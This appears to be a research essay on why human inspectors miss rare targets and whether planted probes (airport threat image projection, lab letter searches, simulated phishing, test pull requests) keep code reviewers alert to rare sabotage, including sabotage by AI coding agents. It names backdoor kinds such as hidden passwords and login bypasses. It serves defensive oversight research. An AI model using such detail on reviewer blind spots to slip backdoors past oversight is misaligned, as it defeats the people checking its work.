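Checking for backdoors in particular could take a very long time. If a reviewer at the company with five malicious changes among 5,000 needs an hour on average to find a backdoor, and each one that escapes leads to a loss of 500,000 hours, then under the model the company should spend more than six hours checking every pull request, or about 31,000 hours in total. That is far less than the expected loss of 2.5 million hours, but few teams have that many reviewer hours available. Koopman proposed concentrating scarce searchers where the target was most likely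 to be. In code, that might mean changes to passwords, permissions or the tools that build the program.

A long record of good work doesn't solve the problem either. Lijo calculates that an auditor must check 352 pieces of work and find no defects to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. The number of audits needed is inversely proportional to the rate, so showing that fewer than one change in 100,000 is malicious would take about 300,000 clean audits. The auditors would also have to recognise every malicious change they saw, and it is not clear that they could.

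Another limitation of the model, when applied to sabotage, is that it assumes a fixed error rate. That is reasonable for accidental bugs, which don't become more common when nobody is looking for them, but attackers can respond to how code is reviewed. If a company announced that its agents were now reliable enough for their work to be merged unread, attackers would have a reason to target those agents, and the low error rate that had justified the decision might not last.

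## Do injected test targets reduce misses?

If people miss rare targets partly because they have stopped expecting them, an organisation could plant extra ones among the real items. Psychologists call these planted targets probes. Many airports already use probes but publish little about the results. Laboratory experiments provide clearer evidence of their effects, though mostly with letters and simulated X-rays.

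### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airports inject test targets with a system called Threat Image Projection (TIP). It occasionally takes an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library and superimposes it on the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the weapon, the system immediately shows that it was fictional. The system also records the screener's responses and calculates the share of fictional weapons found.

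The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires its local directors to check these scores every month and send anyone below a target percentage for remedial training, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a similar rule in the European Union, where screeners who score too low must retrain and pass an X-ray test before returning to work. The TSA also uses the scores to update its image library. It may replace an image that nearly everyone finds, and may check whether one that many people miss is unrealistically hard.

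The TSA wants TIP to measure screeners' performance and to keep them attentive and practised at recognising things they rarely see. There is little public evidence that it helps them find real weapons. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research by Catchpole and colleagues, who found that threat detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP compared with those that had not. Screeners also said that TIP made the work more engaging. These findings are encouraging, but the airports may have differed in other ways, and the improvement could have come from practice or retraining rather than a change in how often screeners expected to see a weapon.

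Much of the other evidence is secret. GAO left the TSA's results out of its public report, and even the target percentage is confidential. The data were also too incomplete to show national trends. Nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP results in 2013, and software problems had kept the system switched off for long periods on some new X-ray machines. The TSA had not looked for national trends in the results it had.

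Screeners at one airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied found 88% of the fictional weapons, and earlier studies reported rates between 80% and 90%. But when 51 of the airport's screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged about a third to be unrealistic. Some images showed a weapon where no attacker would hide one, such as a gun on top of a small purse. In others, the weapon seemed to pass through another object. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the weapon was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

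Screeners probably find unrealistic weapons more easily than real ones, so the 88% likely overstates the share of real weapons they would catch. They might also learn to look for signs of editing, which would raise their scores without helping them find real weapons. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on TIP also do better on a certification test.

The TSA had a similar problem with another kind of test, in which people try to carry forbidden items through a checkpoint. When an outside contractor ran these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than when local TSA staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Several airports had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

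### Bursts of common targets

The first convincing laboratory result came in 2007, when Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people find more rare targets was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common.

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) describe an experiment in which volunteers searched simulated X-rays of luggage. The volunteers began with 300 practice images, half of which contained a target, and then searched 1,000 images at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these 1,000 images, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images. Half of the images in each burst contained a target, and the volunteers received feedback during the bursts. They missed no larger a share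 of targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same, so the bursts had made them more willing to report a target without improving their ability to recognise one.

Caruso and colleagues explain this by noting that the volunteers got feedback only during the bursts, so they based their idea of how common targets were on the bursts and carried it over to the rest of the search. Two experiments with false feedback support this explanation by showing that people report targets more often when they merely believe they are missing a lot of them. Schwark and colleagues told volunteers that 20% of their correct "no" answers had been misses. Hits and false alarms both rose, although the researchers hadn't added any targets. Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in a simulated mammography task, and their volunteers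 became too willing to report cancer.

Wolfe and his colleagues used bursts again in a 2013 study of newly trained airport screeners. The screeners became more willing to report threats during the bursts and in the low-prevalence searches that followed. Their sensitivity also rose this time, as it had in a 2011 study of specialists who read cervical smears. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts can restore sensitivity only where rarity has reduced it. With the images used in 2007, rarity had changed only the criterion.

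The effect of a burst fades after a few dozen searches, so an inspector with thousands of items to check would need bursts all day and would have to stop the real work for each one. An alternative is to scatter single probes through the work, as TIP does.

### Probes scattered through the search

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (January 2026), Becker and three colleagues tested this in four experiments. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among 12 letters. The others were Ls drawn to look rather like Ts. Each student did a control block of 250 searches without feedback, 10% of which contained a T. In another block, they did 250 searches of the same kind plus 50 extra ones with feedback.

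About half of the students did the extra searches in a single burst in the middle of the block, and half of those searches contained a T. For the rest, the researchers scattered the extra searches through the block, and all 50 contained a T. After a student answered one of these probes, the display stayed on the screen for three seconds with a red circle around the T, so even a student who had missed it would see where it was.

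On the ordinary searches alone, both methods raised the hit rate, and their benefits did not detectably differ. False alarms stayed at about 1%. Students took 8% longer to answer "no", which suggests that they searched more thoroughly.

In this experiment, the probes were exactly what the students were looking for. Real inspectors look for many different things, and nobody can plant an example of each. The second experiment therefore had 160 students look for two targets at once, a T among Ls and an O among Qs. In the control block, each target appeared in 15 of 150 searches. The other block added 50 probes, and the researchers varied how many contained each target.

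The table shows how the students' hit rates for a target changed, depending on how often the researchers had probed it. The gain is in Cohen's d, the average improvement divided by the spread of improvements between students. Prevalence is calculated from the numbers of searches and includes the probes.

| Probes containing this target | Its prevalence in the control block | Its prevalence with probes | Gain in hit rate (d) |
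|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 10% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 10 of 50 | 10% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 25 of 50 | 10% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 40 of 50 | 10% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 50 of 50 | 10% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

The students were no better at finding a target that never appeared in the probes, even though they again took longer to answer "no" when there were probes. This may be because adding 50 probes of one kind made the other target a smaller share of everything the students saw. If people adjust to the prevalence of each kind separately, the students should have expected the unprobed target slightly less than before.

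### Where people look

The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students while they searched for the same two targets among 24 items. One target appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. The hit rate across both targets rose from 68.0% without probes to 75.6% with them.

The eye movements helped to show why. With probes, students looked at an average of 16.8 items before answering "no", compared with 16.5 without. That is no real difference, and they should have looked at more items if probes made them search for longer. Probes also didn't reliably change how often students looked straight at a target and failed to report it. These errors should have become less common if probes made students accept weaker evidence.

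Instead, misses in which students never looked at the target fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of the searches that contained one. The probes also changed how students guided their search. In searches without a target, students began by looking mostly at items that resembled the often-probed one, such as Qs when most of the probes contained an O. This preference lasted for about 12 glances.

This explains why the benefit was specific. A student whose attention goes to round shapes finds an O sooner but is no better at finding a T. The researchers don't rule out that probes also make people search longer, since students took longer to answer "no" in the other three experiments. The eye tracker may have made everyone more careful in this experiment, which would have hidden such an effect.

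### Whether the feedback matters

Probes might work because they make targets more common, or because the feedback teaches or motivates people. To separate these explanations, the fourth experiment gave feedback on the probes to 43 students and none to 38 others, who couldn't tell a probe from an ordinary search. As before, 80% of the probes contained one target and 20% the other. These are the hit rates for the two groups combined:

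| | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| **Often-probed target** | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| **Rarely probed target** | 66.9% | 69.9% |

Students missed the often-probed target 21.1% of the time instead of 29.5%, so the probes removed more than a quarter of those misses. The improvement for the rarely probed target was not statistically significant.

Feedback made no detectable difference to the size of the benefit. Students who received no feedback still found more of the often-probed targets, so coming across more targets was enough. The researchers conclude that probes work mainly by raising perceived prevalence, which is how common people think a particular target is.

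They still recommend feedback. A student who misses a probe and isn't told has no reason to think that targets are more common, and students without feedback missed about 30% of the probes. The group with feedback also had a higher overall hit rate, 75.1% against 68.0%, but this is weak evidence for feedback because it includes the control block, in which neither group received any. Detection of the rarely probed target improved reliably only in the group with feedback, and even that result depends on a one-sided test.

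Feedback on probes also differs from the answer-by-answer feedback that worsens the low-prevalence effect. Every probe contains a target, so the only mistake its feedback can reveal is a miss.

### Planted tumours or a second reader

Chen and Howe had already tried something similar for breast screening, with less success. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe wondered whether it would be better to have only one radiologist read each real image, and have that radiologist also read many extra images, all with a known tumour. This would take about the same total effort.

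Chen and Howe tested the idea on students, using simplified images. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images, and planted targets, which they call catch trials, raised the total to 44%. They told the students about the planted targets and why they were there, because a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists. Students looked for a faint T against a noisy background in one experiment and a fuzzy disc that imitated a malignant tumour in the other.

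To compare the two systems, Chen and Howe resampled their data many times and counted how often each measure came out higher with planted targets than with two readers:

| | Odds that it was higher, faint letters | Odds that it was higher, tumour-like discs |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate** | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| **False alarm rate** | 6 to 1 | Over 1,000 to 1 |
| **Sensitivity (d')** | 3 to 1 | Slightly worse than even |

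Planted targets probably helped the students find more real ones in both experiments. But with the tumour-like discs, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity didn't improve. Chen and Howe decided that the extra false alarms outweighed the benefit and advised against a clinical trial.

Their result is weaker evidence against probes than it first appears. They compared planted targets with a second reader, whereas the 2026 experiments compared probes with nothing. A single reader with planted targets probably found more tumours than two readers without them. The two systems also had different rules for confirming a suspicion. With planted targets, a marked image counted as a target if either of two reviewers agreed, but when two ordinary readers disagreed, only one reviewer looked at the image. The extra chance of confirmation would have raised both hits and false alarms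 even without planted targets. The estimates are also rough, because only 14 people did the initial reading in each experiment.

### Why probes sometimes raise false alarms

The results most likely differ because one target was easier to recognise than the other. A T is unmistakable once someone looks directly at it, so students who missed one had often not looked at it. Probes got them to look at the right shapes, with almost no increase in false alarms. A fuzzy disc on a noisy background can remain doubtful even after a long look. When people expect more discs, they answer "yes" more often when unsure, and many of those answers are wrong.

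The 2026 experiments also could not have clearly revealed a small shift in criterion. False alarms were so rare that the researchers could not calculate d'. If students in the fourth experiment had a false alarm rate of 1% before the probes, and the rise in hits from 70.5% to 78.9% came entirely from a looser criterion, the standard formulas imply that their false alarm rate would have risen to only about 2%, or roughly one more false alarm per student. The researchers saw no sign of even this small increase, and the eye-tracking results also count against a looser criterion, but harder targets would make a better test.

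The difference between loosening the criterion and guiding search better matters a great deal when real targets are very rare. Take a hypothetical inspector with a d' of 2.5 who catches 70% of targets and raises false alarms on 2.4% of harmless items. Suppose probes raise the hit rate to 80% only by loosening the criterion. False alarms then rise to 4.9%. If 10% of items are targets, the inspector raises about two extra false alarms for each extra target caught. If one item in 1,000 is a target, that number is about 250. Better search guidance would bring the same improvement with far fewer extra false alarms, because the inspector would notice targets they had overlooked instead of accepting weaker evidence.

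Which of these happens probably depends on why the inspector was missing targets. Probes can direct attention to targets the inspector would recognise at once, but if a target looks harmless even on close inspection, they can do little except make the inspector more suspicious of everything that resembles it.

### How similar a probe must be

A probe doesn't have to be an exact copy of the real target. In the 2007 bursts, volunteers looked for guns and knives, and the bursts helped even though their weapons were different from those in the real searches. In another of the 2007 experiments, people were better at finding a rare tool when a different tool appeared often. But when a water bottle appeared in 44% of the images, people missed just as many of the guns that appeared in 1%.

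Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task*, tested probes that looked nothing like the target, an idea they took from lifeguarding. Volunteers watched grey discs that kept fading and brightening, and had to notice any that stayed faint for too long, as a lifeguard might notice a swimmer who doesn't come up. Some volunteers also had to report a red circle that occasionally flashed on the screen. This extra task narrowed the gap between rare and common targets, but only because people missed more of the common ones, and they were no better at finding the rare ones. The red circles may have kept them busy, but gave them no practice at noticing a disc that had stayed faint.

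It is less clear whether probes help when they resemble the target in meaning but not in appearance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* raises the possibility that a varied set of guns, knives and bombs could prime people for weapons in general. Earlier research has found that categories and meanings can guide a search, as colours and shapes can. But the researchers haven't tested this for probes. They deliberately made their Ts and Os as different as possible, so the total lack of benefit for an unprobed target may be an extreme case.

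### How many probes it takes

All of these experiments used many probes. The table shows the doses, calculated from the number of searches in each design. The burst figures include only the planted images that contained a target.

| | Real prevalence | Planted targets per 100 real items | Planted targets per real target | Prevalence including planted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bursts, 2007** | 2% | 20 | 10 | 16% |
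| **Scattered probes, one target** | 10% | 20 | 2 | 25% |
| **Scattered probes, two targets** | 20% | 33 | 1.7 | 40% |
| **Planted tumours** | 4% | 71 | 18 | 44% |

The evidence of a benefit is therefore strongest for targets that resemble the probes and are easy to recognise, with one probe for every three to five real items. The highest probe rate in the table came with the largest rise in false alarms. The images in that experiment were also harder, so this doesn't prove that the higher rate caused the rise, but an inspector who comes to expect a target in almost half of all items has good reason to report doubtful ones.

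When real targets are very rare, probes have to supply nearly all of the prevalence. To reach a prevalence of P, an organisation needs P / (1 − P) probes for each real item. A prevalence of 25% takes one probe for every three real items, 10% takes one for every nine, and 1% takes one for every 99. Inspectors have to check the probes too, so a prevalence of 25% gives them a third more work.

None of these experiments tested a rate as low as one probe in 100 items. The logarithmic curve from the airport phone game suggests that this rate could help where real targets are extremely rare, since going from one target in 100,000 items to one in 100 is three tenfold increases. But that curve came from comparing different kinds of item, not from adding probes.

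Detection improved little for the target that appeared in only ten of the 50 probes, but this doesn't show whether sparse probes work. The target's prevalence had risen only from 10% to 12.5%, a small change even on a logarithmic scale. To test sparse probes, researchers would have to start from a prevalence far below 1% and add one probe per 100 items. They would also need an enormous number of searches, because they could measure the benefit only on the few real targets.

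## How would test pull requests work in a code review queue?

A test pull request is an unmergeable code change with a flaw planted in it to check whether reviewers notice. No organisation appears to have published results from using them.

The closest attempt at test pull requests may be *Mock introducing vulnerability in important Bitcoin projects* (Prayank, 2021), which proposed sending Bitcoin projects changes that fixed real issues but also introduced vulnerabilities, to see how reviewers responded. Prayank named ten projects, then cut the list to three. Nine months later, another developer pointed out that no public report had appeared and asked whether one of the projects now contained a vulnerability. A company could run such tests more easily because it controls its repositories and employs its reviewers.

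### Building and running a test

An organisation first has to choose which flaws to plant. Records of past mistakes are a good place to start. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) sorts 187 bugs that reviewers overlooked in GitHub projects into ten categories. But those bugs were accidents, so the organisation would also need examples of sabotage, such as a hidden password or a login check that a particular username can skip.

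The flaw then has to go into a realistic change. For *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, the researcher copied ten open-source projects and wrote 30 pull requests for them. Each added a small, plausible feature in the project's style, and 25 contained planted defects. Before opening a pull request, the researcher wrote a rule for recognising each defect in it. The researcher also checked that the rule found the defect in the new code but not in the old code.

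It might take less effort to copy a real pull request from an agent and add a flaw to the copy, much as airports add fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags. After the test, the reviewer could review the original, so the time spent reading the copy wouldn't be entirely wasted.

The test should reach reviewers through the normal queue, from the same account as the agent's other work. One developer in the Bitcoin discussion warned that reviewers come to trust long-standing contributors and check them less. Tests from new accounts would not measure this effect. Colleagues may also warn each other about a test. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study of fake phishing emails, reduced this risk by dividing staff into 30 groups and varying the sending times. It also never sent anyone the same template twice.

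A visible label would reveal the test, so the block on merging should take effect only when someone tries to merge. The server could keep a private list of tests and refuse to merge any pull request on it. Many projects run new code automatically before anyone reviews it, so a planted backdoor must have no access to real passwords or data. Prayank noted that developers sometimes use code from unmerged pull requests, so the organisation should delete the branch as soon as the test ends.

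Reviewers should learn the result as soon as they decide. If nearly every backdoor they see is a test, they may stop treating backdoors as urgent. When a reviewer reports a change, the system should therefore either confirm that it was a test or alert the security team to a possible real attack. An attacker might also claim afterwards that a real backdoor was only a test, as another developer pointed out in the Bitcoin discussion. To prevent this, several people should approve and record each test in advance.

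Finally, the organisation has to record what the reviewer noticed. A reviewer might reject a test pull request because it is badly written, or correct the flaw as an ordinary bug. Either response stops the change, but it doesn't count as a hit because the reviewer didn't suspect malice. False alarms are the harmless pull requests in the real queue that reviewers flag as malicious.

### How many tests it takes to change expectations

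Suppose that M of N real pull requests are malicious. To raise the prevalence that reviewers experience to P, an organisation needs

number of tests = (P × N − M) / (1 − P)

If one in 1,000 real pull requests is malicious, the results are:

| Prevalence including tests | Tests per 1,000 real pull requests | Extra reviewing at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1.5 hours |
| 5% | 52 | 8.7 hours |
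| 10% | 110 | 18 hours |
| 25% | 332 | 55 hours |

Reading the 1,000 real pull requests takes about 167 hours, and a prevalence of 5% adds only about 5% to that. But in the laboratory experiments where probes helped, the total prevalence was at least 16%, so the effect of 5% is hard to predict.

Raising prevalence from 0.1% to 5% is a fiftyfold increase. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's search for tools, the miss rate was 30% at 1% prevalence and 7% at 50%, which is also a fiftyfold difference in prevalence. If misses depend on the logarithm of prevalence, 52 tests might bring a similar improvement. The straight-line trend in Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis implies a much smaller benefit, with the criterion shifting by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with an average of 1.8 in their experiments.

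The nine hours also don't include all the extra work. Someone has to prepare the tests, and if each takes an hour, that adds another 52 hours, although an AI system could do much of this. Reviewers may also raise more false alarms. If their false alarm rate rose from 2.4% to 4.9%, as it did for the hypothetical inspector with the looser criterion, they would wrongly report about 25 more of every 1,000 harmless changes. At half an hour each, these false alarms would take longer to resolve than the tests take to review.

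A team could save time by testing only where an attack would do the most damage. If 100 of the 1,000 pull requests affect passwords, permissions or the tools that build the program, five tests would raise the prevalence in that group to about 5%. But reviewers might learn that tests never appear elsewhere and read the other 900 less carefully.

### How many tests it takes to measure reviewers

Measuring how often reviewers catch planted flaws takes far fewer tests. If they catch a share p of n tests, the Wilson method gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for their true hit rate:

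[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

| Tests caught | Hit rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

Fifty tests a year are enough to show whether a team catches most planted flaws or only a few. If ten reviewers each read 2,000 real changes a year, planting enough flawed changes to make up 5% of the queue would take more than 1,000 tests. With 50 tests, each reviewer would get only about five, which is far too few to compare individuals or decide who needs retraining.

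Using few tests should also keep the result close to reviewers' normal performance on flaws of that kind, because fifty tests among 20,000 changes hardly alter what reviewers expect. If 5% of the queue is tests, the score measures how well people review when they meet about two planted flaws a week. An organisation that stopped the tests after a good score could not assume that reviewers would stay as alert.

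### Estimating how many real flaws remain

Software testers have long used planted flaws to estimate how many real ones a program contains. According to Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Mills developed this method, called defect seeding, in 1972. One person plants S flaws in a program and another looks for flaws of any kind. If the second person finds s of the planted flaws and n real ones, then

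estimated number of real flaws = nS / s

*Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997) gives an example in which testers find 31 of 50 planted defects and 600 real ones. The estimated total is 600 × 50 / 31, or about 970 real defects, so about 370 remain. According to the article, people often forget to remove the planted defects afterwards. Test pull requests largely avoid this problem because the flaw never enters the main version of the program.

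The method assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are harder to find, the estimate will be too low:

average estimate ≈ true number × (hit rate for real flaws / hit rate for planted flaws)

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted flaws (80%) but only two of ten malicious changes (20%). The formula then gives an estimate of 2 × 50 / 40, or 2.5, malicious changes in total. The organisation would conclude that at most one had got through, when eight had.

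Aurigemma and Panko explain that people tend to plant errors that are easy to define and manage. They cite earlier research in which planting errors worked for estimating the number of easy errors but failed for hard ones. In their own study of spreadsheets, people found natural errors about as often as participants in other studies had found planted ones. But two error-checking programs were almost useless on the natural errors, whereas other programs in an earlier study had found as many as 84% of the planted errors.

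In one way, test pull requests are more realistic than planted bugs, because people design both test pull requests and backdoors on purpose. But an attacker who has spent months preparing will probably hide a backdoor better than an engineer who has an hour to write a test.

When attacks are extremely rare, reviewers will usually find none, and the formula then gives an estimate of zero however many they have missed. That estimate is reassuring only if reviewers catch a high share of real attacks. With a hit rate of 80%, the chance of missing two malicious changes out of two is only 4%, but with a hit rate of 20%, the chance of missing ten out of ten is 11%. Test pull requests can't show which hit rate is closer to the truth unless the planted flaws are as well hidden as the real ones.

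### Whether reviewers learn only the planted flaws

The biggest weakness of test pull requests is that they may train reviewers to notice only the types of flaw the organisation plants. In the letter searches, people got no better at finding a target that never appeared in the probes.

An experiment on code review found a similarly narrow effect. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to review a change with three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. Some of the developers saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. In one version of the experiment, the comment was about a function that didn't check for a missing value in its inputs, a problem that reviewers seldom look for. These are the shares of reviewers who found the remaining bugs:

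| | With the comment | Without the comment |
|---|---|---|
| **Second bug of the same type** | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| **Bug of the other type** | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |

The comment greatly improved detection of the same type of bug, but the difference for the other type was not statistically significant. In the second version, where the comment was about a type of bug that reviewers normally look for, it made no clear difference to detection of either type. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers to check things they would otherwise forget.

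This suggests that tests would help most with unfamiliar kinds of sabotage, since reviewers already look for common flaws. But the groups were small, and the comment appeared in the same change as the second bug. At a prevalence of 5%, a reviewer would read about 19 harmless changes between tests, and the effect might not last that long.

An organisation could plant many types of flaw so that reviewers don't learn to look for just one, but each type would then be rarer. If 52 tests cover ten types equally, each type appears in only about 0.5% of pull requests. Variety would work better if reviewers came to see all ten as examples of one broader category, such as code that the task didn't require.

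The organisation could find out whether this happens by giving one group of reviewers frequent tests of nine of the ten types and a second group no tests, then showing both groups examples of the tenth type. If the first group caught more of them, its alertness would have carried over to an unfamiliar flaw. This would need about 170 examples in each group, as would a direct test of the low-prevalence effect in code review.

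### What simulated phishing suggests

Many companies already run a similar test. They send employees harmless imitations of phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a short lesson. UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, tried this on 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023, as Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. It randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent everyone one simulated email a month. Four groups got different kinds of lesson when they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error page.

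The lessons had little effect. On average, employees in the four training groups clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer of the emails than those who saw the error page. Few people spent long on the lessons, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds.

The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Code reviewers' scores could likewise rise from one month to the next just because the tests got easier. To avoid this, an organisation could give different reviewers the same tests in different random orders.

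The trial gives less reason to doubt the tests than the lessons, because all five groups received the simulated emails, so the comparison can't show whether the emails themselves made people more alert. In the letter searches, probes helped even without feedback. Simulated attacks were also very rare at the hospital. If an employee receives 1,000 emails a month, one simulated attack adds only 0.1 percentage points to the prevalence of attacks.

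Earlier trials also cast doubt on whether phishing lessons work. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which trained employees did worse than untrained ones. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for anyone who failed another test. Ho and colleagues think the main benefit comes from reminding people that phishing exists.

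Mindfulness training may be less tied to particular examples. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 university students and staff. Some received mindfulness training, some learned additional rules for spotting phishing, and others had no training. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less likely than the other two to fall for a simulated attack. If this carries over to code, reviewers might gain more from learning to stop and question a change than from memorising the flaws in past tests.

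### Whether reviewers have to agree

Covert tests deceive the people being tested, and some of them resent it. *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) found that some staff at a university hospital reacted to simulated phishing with fear, shame, guilt or hostility.

Testing volunteers without their consent caused a serious dispute in the Linux kernel project. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the project several small changes from anonymous email addresses. Three of the changes contained deliberate bugs. The developers accepted none of these three "for various reasons, not necessarily related to the bugs themselves", according to a statement by the programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the researchers' paper. The experiment is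 therefore weak evidence of how well the developers could detect planted flaws.

The committee criticised the researchers for deceiving the developers, not debriefing them and risking bugs in critical software. It argued that they could have learned at least as much from an experiment on a simulated project, with far less potential for harm. The researchers withdrew the paper, and their department apologised in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

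The damage went well beyond the time developers spent on three bad changes. When the same research group submitted more changes in April 2021, the project no longer trusted the group, although the university says the changes were sent in good faith. Developers then re-examined earlier contributions from the paper's authors. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), 85 people helped.

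The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* now require researchers to get the explicit agreement of any developers they experiment on. Developers have agreed to receive contributions made in good faith, but not changes with intentional flaws.

A company can ask its reviewers to agree to tests in general without telling them which changes are tests. The hospital employees knew that simulated phishing took place but not when, and their employer assured them that the results wouldn't affect their jobs. Announcing the tests need not reduce their effect on alertness and might even increase it, because tests are supposed to work by making reviewers expect more malicious changes. However, reviewers who know they are being measured may be more careful than usual and score better than they normally would.

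Volunteer projects face a harder choice about whether to let contributors opt out of tests. In the Bitcoin discussion, one developer said that every test wastes contributors' time and that people should at least be able to opt out. Another replied that nobody can opt out of a real attack. The second developer suggested attaching a coded marker to every change. People who didn't want to take part could check the marker with a simple program to see whether the change was a test, and everyone else would have to avoid checking.

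The Linux rule is stricter because it requires people to opt in. This protects volunteers better, but those who agree to take part may be unusually careful or have more time than others. If the busiest maintainers, who approve the most code, decline, the project will learn least about them.

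## Which other changes to human review reduce misses?

Planted tests take time to write and review, so an organisation might prefer to change how people review real contributions. Psychologists have tried slowing people down, giving them partners, rewarding them and telling them they were doing badly. Many of these attempts did little to help people find rare targets, and some of the successful ones also produced more false alarms. The best direct evidence from code supports simply asking reviewers to look for security flaws.

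### Slower and more thorough searches

Chen and Howe report that forcing volunteers to answer more slowly, as Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues did in 2007, did not reduce misses when the search was difficult. Slower answers ought to help if people miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe instead divided the search by showing volunteers half of the items and adding the rest a second later, either in a separate part of the screen or mixed in with the first half. Neither version helped people find more rare targets.

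A review tool could impose similar rules, for instance by disabling the approve button for five minutes or showing one file at a time. But a reviewer can spend the delay on other work instead of reading the diff. Early stopping may also matter less in code review, since people judging security alerts spent longer on each one when attacks were rare.

A tool could also show reviewers which parts of a change they haven't looked at. This might help in picture searches, where people often miss a rare target because they never look at it. However, *No stone unturned* (2026) suggests that rarity can make people less accurate even when they explore just as much. It examined interactive search, in which people reveal what they are searching through as they go. When targets were rare, people were less accurate, but they revealed about as much and took about as long. The data on how much they revealed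 were roughly ten times as likely if prevalence made no difference as if it did. A reminder about unexplored areas would therefore probably not have removed the drop in accuracy.

Code is more like this than like a picture in that a reviewer has to open files and scroll. A record of what appeared on the screen could catch a reviewer who approved a change without opening all of its files, but not one who scrolled past a backdoor and took it for ordinary code.

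### A second reader

If two readers each miss 30% of targets and their misses are independent, together they would miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). That would undo most of the low-prevalence effect that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found when people searched for tools.

In *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips had volunteers look for a rare tumour in mammograms, alone or in pairs, and let them correct hasty key presses. Pairs missed substantially fewer tumours, whether they sat together or in different rooms. Pairs who sat together became better at telling tumours from healthy tissue. When they sat in separate rooms, their combined answers shifted towards reporting a tumour, as one would expect if a report from either person counts.

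The earlier evidence was less encouraging. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, two people searched the same luggage X-rays. According to Chen and Howe, the pair missed as many weapons as the better of the two would have missed alone. If one person missed a weapon, the other tended to miss it too. Kunar and colleagues describe the same experiment as showing a small reduction in misses, and suggest that hasty key presses may have distorted the result. But a second person should be particularly good at catching such random slips, so removing them should make a partner look less useful.

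Results from clinics also conflict. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Taylor and Potts in which double reading found more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women, but they also cite later studies of digital mammography that found no significant difference. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009) compared eight radiologists with the 28 pairs they could form. A single reader found 63.9% of the cancers on average, and a pair who discussed their disagreements found 68.6%. A pair would have found 87% if the two readers' misses had been independent and a report from either had been enough.

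Part of that gap has other explanations. The discussion could overrule a correct suspicion, as it did for one cancer, and some of the cancers found between screenings may not have been visible on the earlier images. Still, the improvement was less than a quarter of what would be expected if readers' misses were independent.

### Why two people miss the same targets

Some targets are hard for everyone. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, showed people the same displays twice to separate random misses from repeatable ones. If misses are random, the chance of missing a target both times is the square of the chance of missing it once. Misses followed this pattern when volunteers looked for plainly visible white letters on a grey background.

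People are more likely to miss the same target twice when it is camouflaged. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, had 22 people search displays that sometimes contained one clear T and one faint T. People missed the same letter twice in 12.8% of these displays, compared with the 6.8% expected if misses were random, and the excess was largest for the faint letters. These experiments tested one person looking twice, but two people with similar eyesight and training may also tend to miss the same targets.

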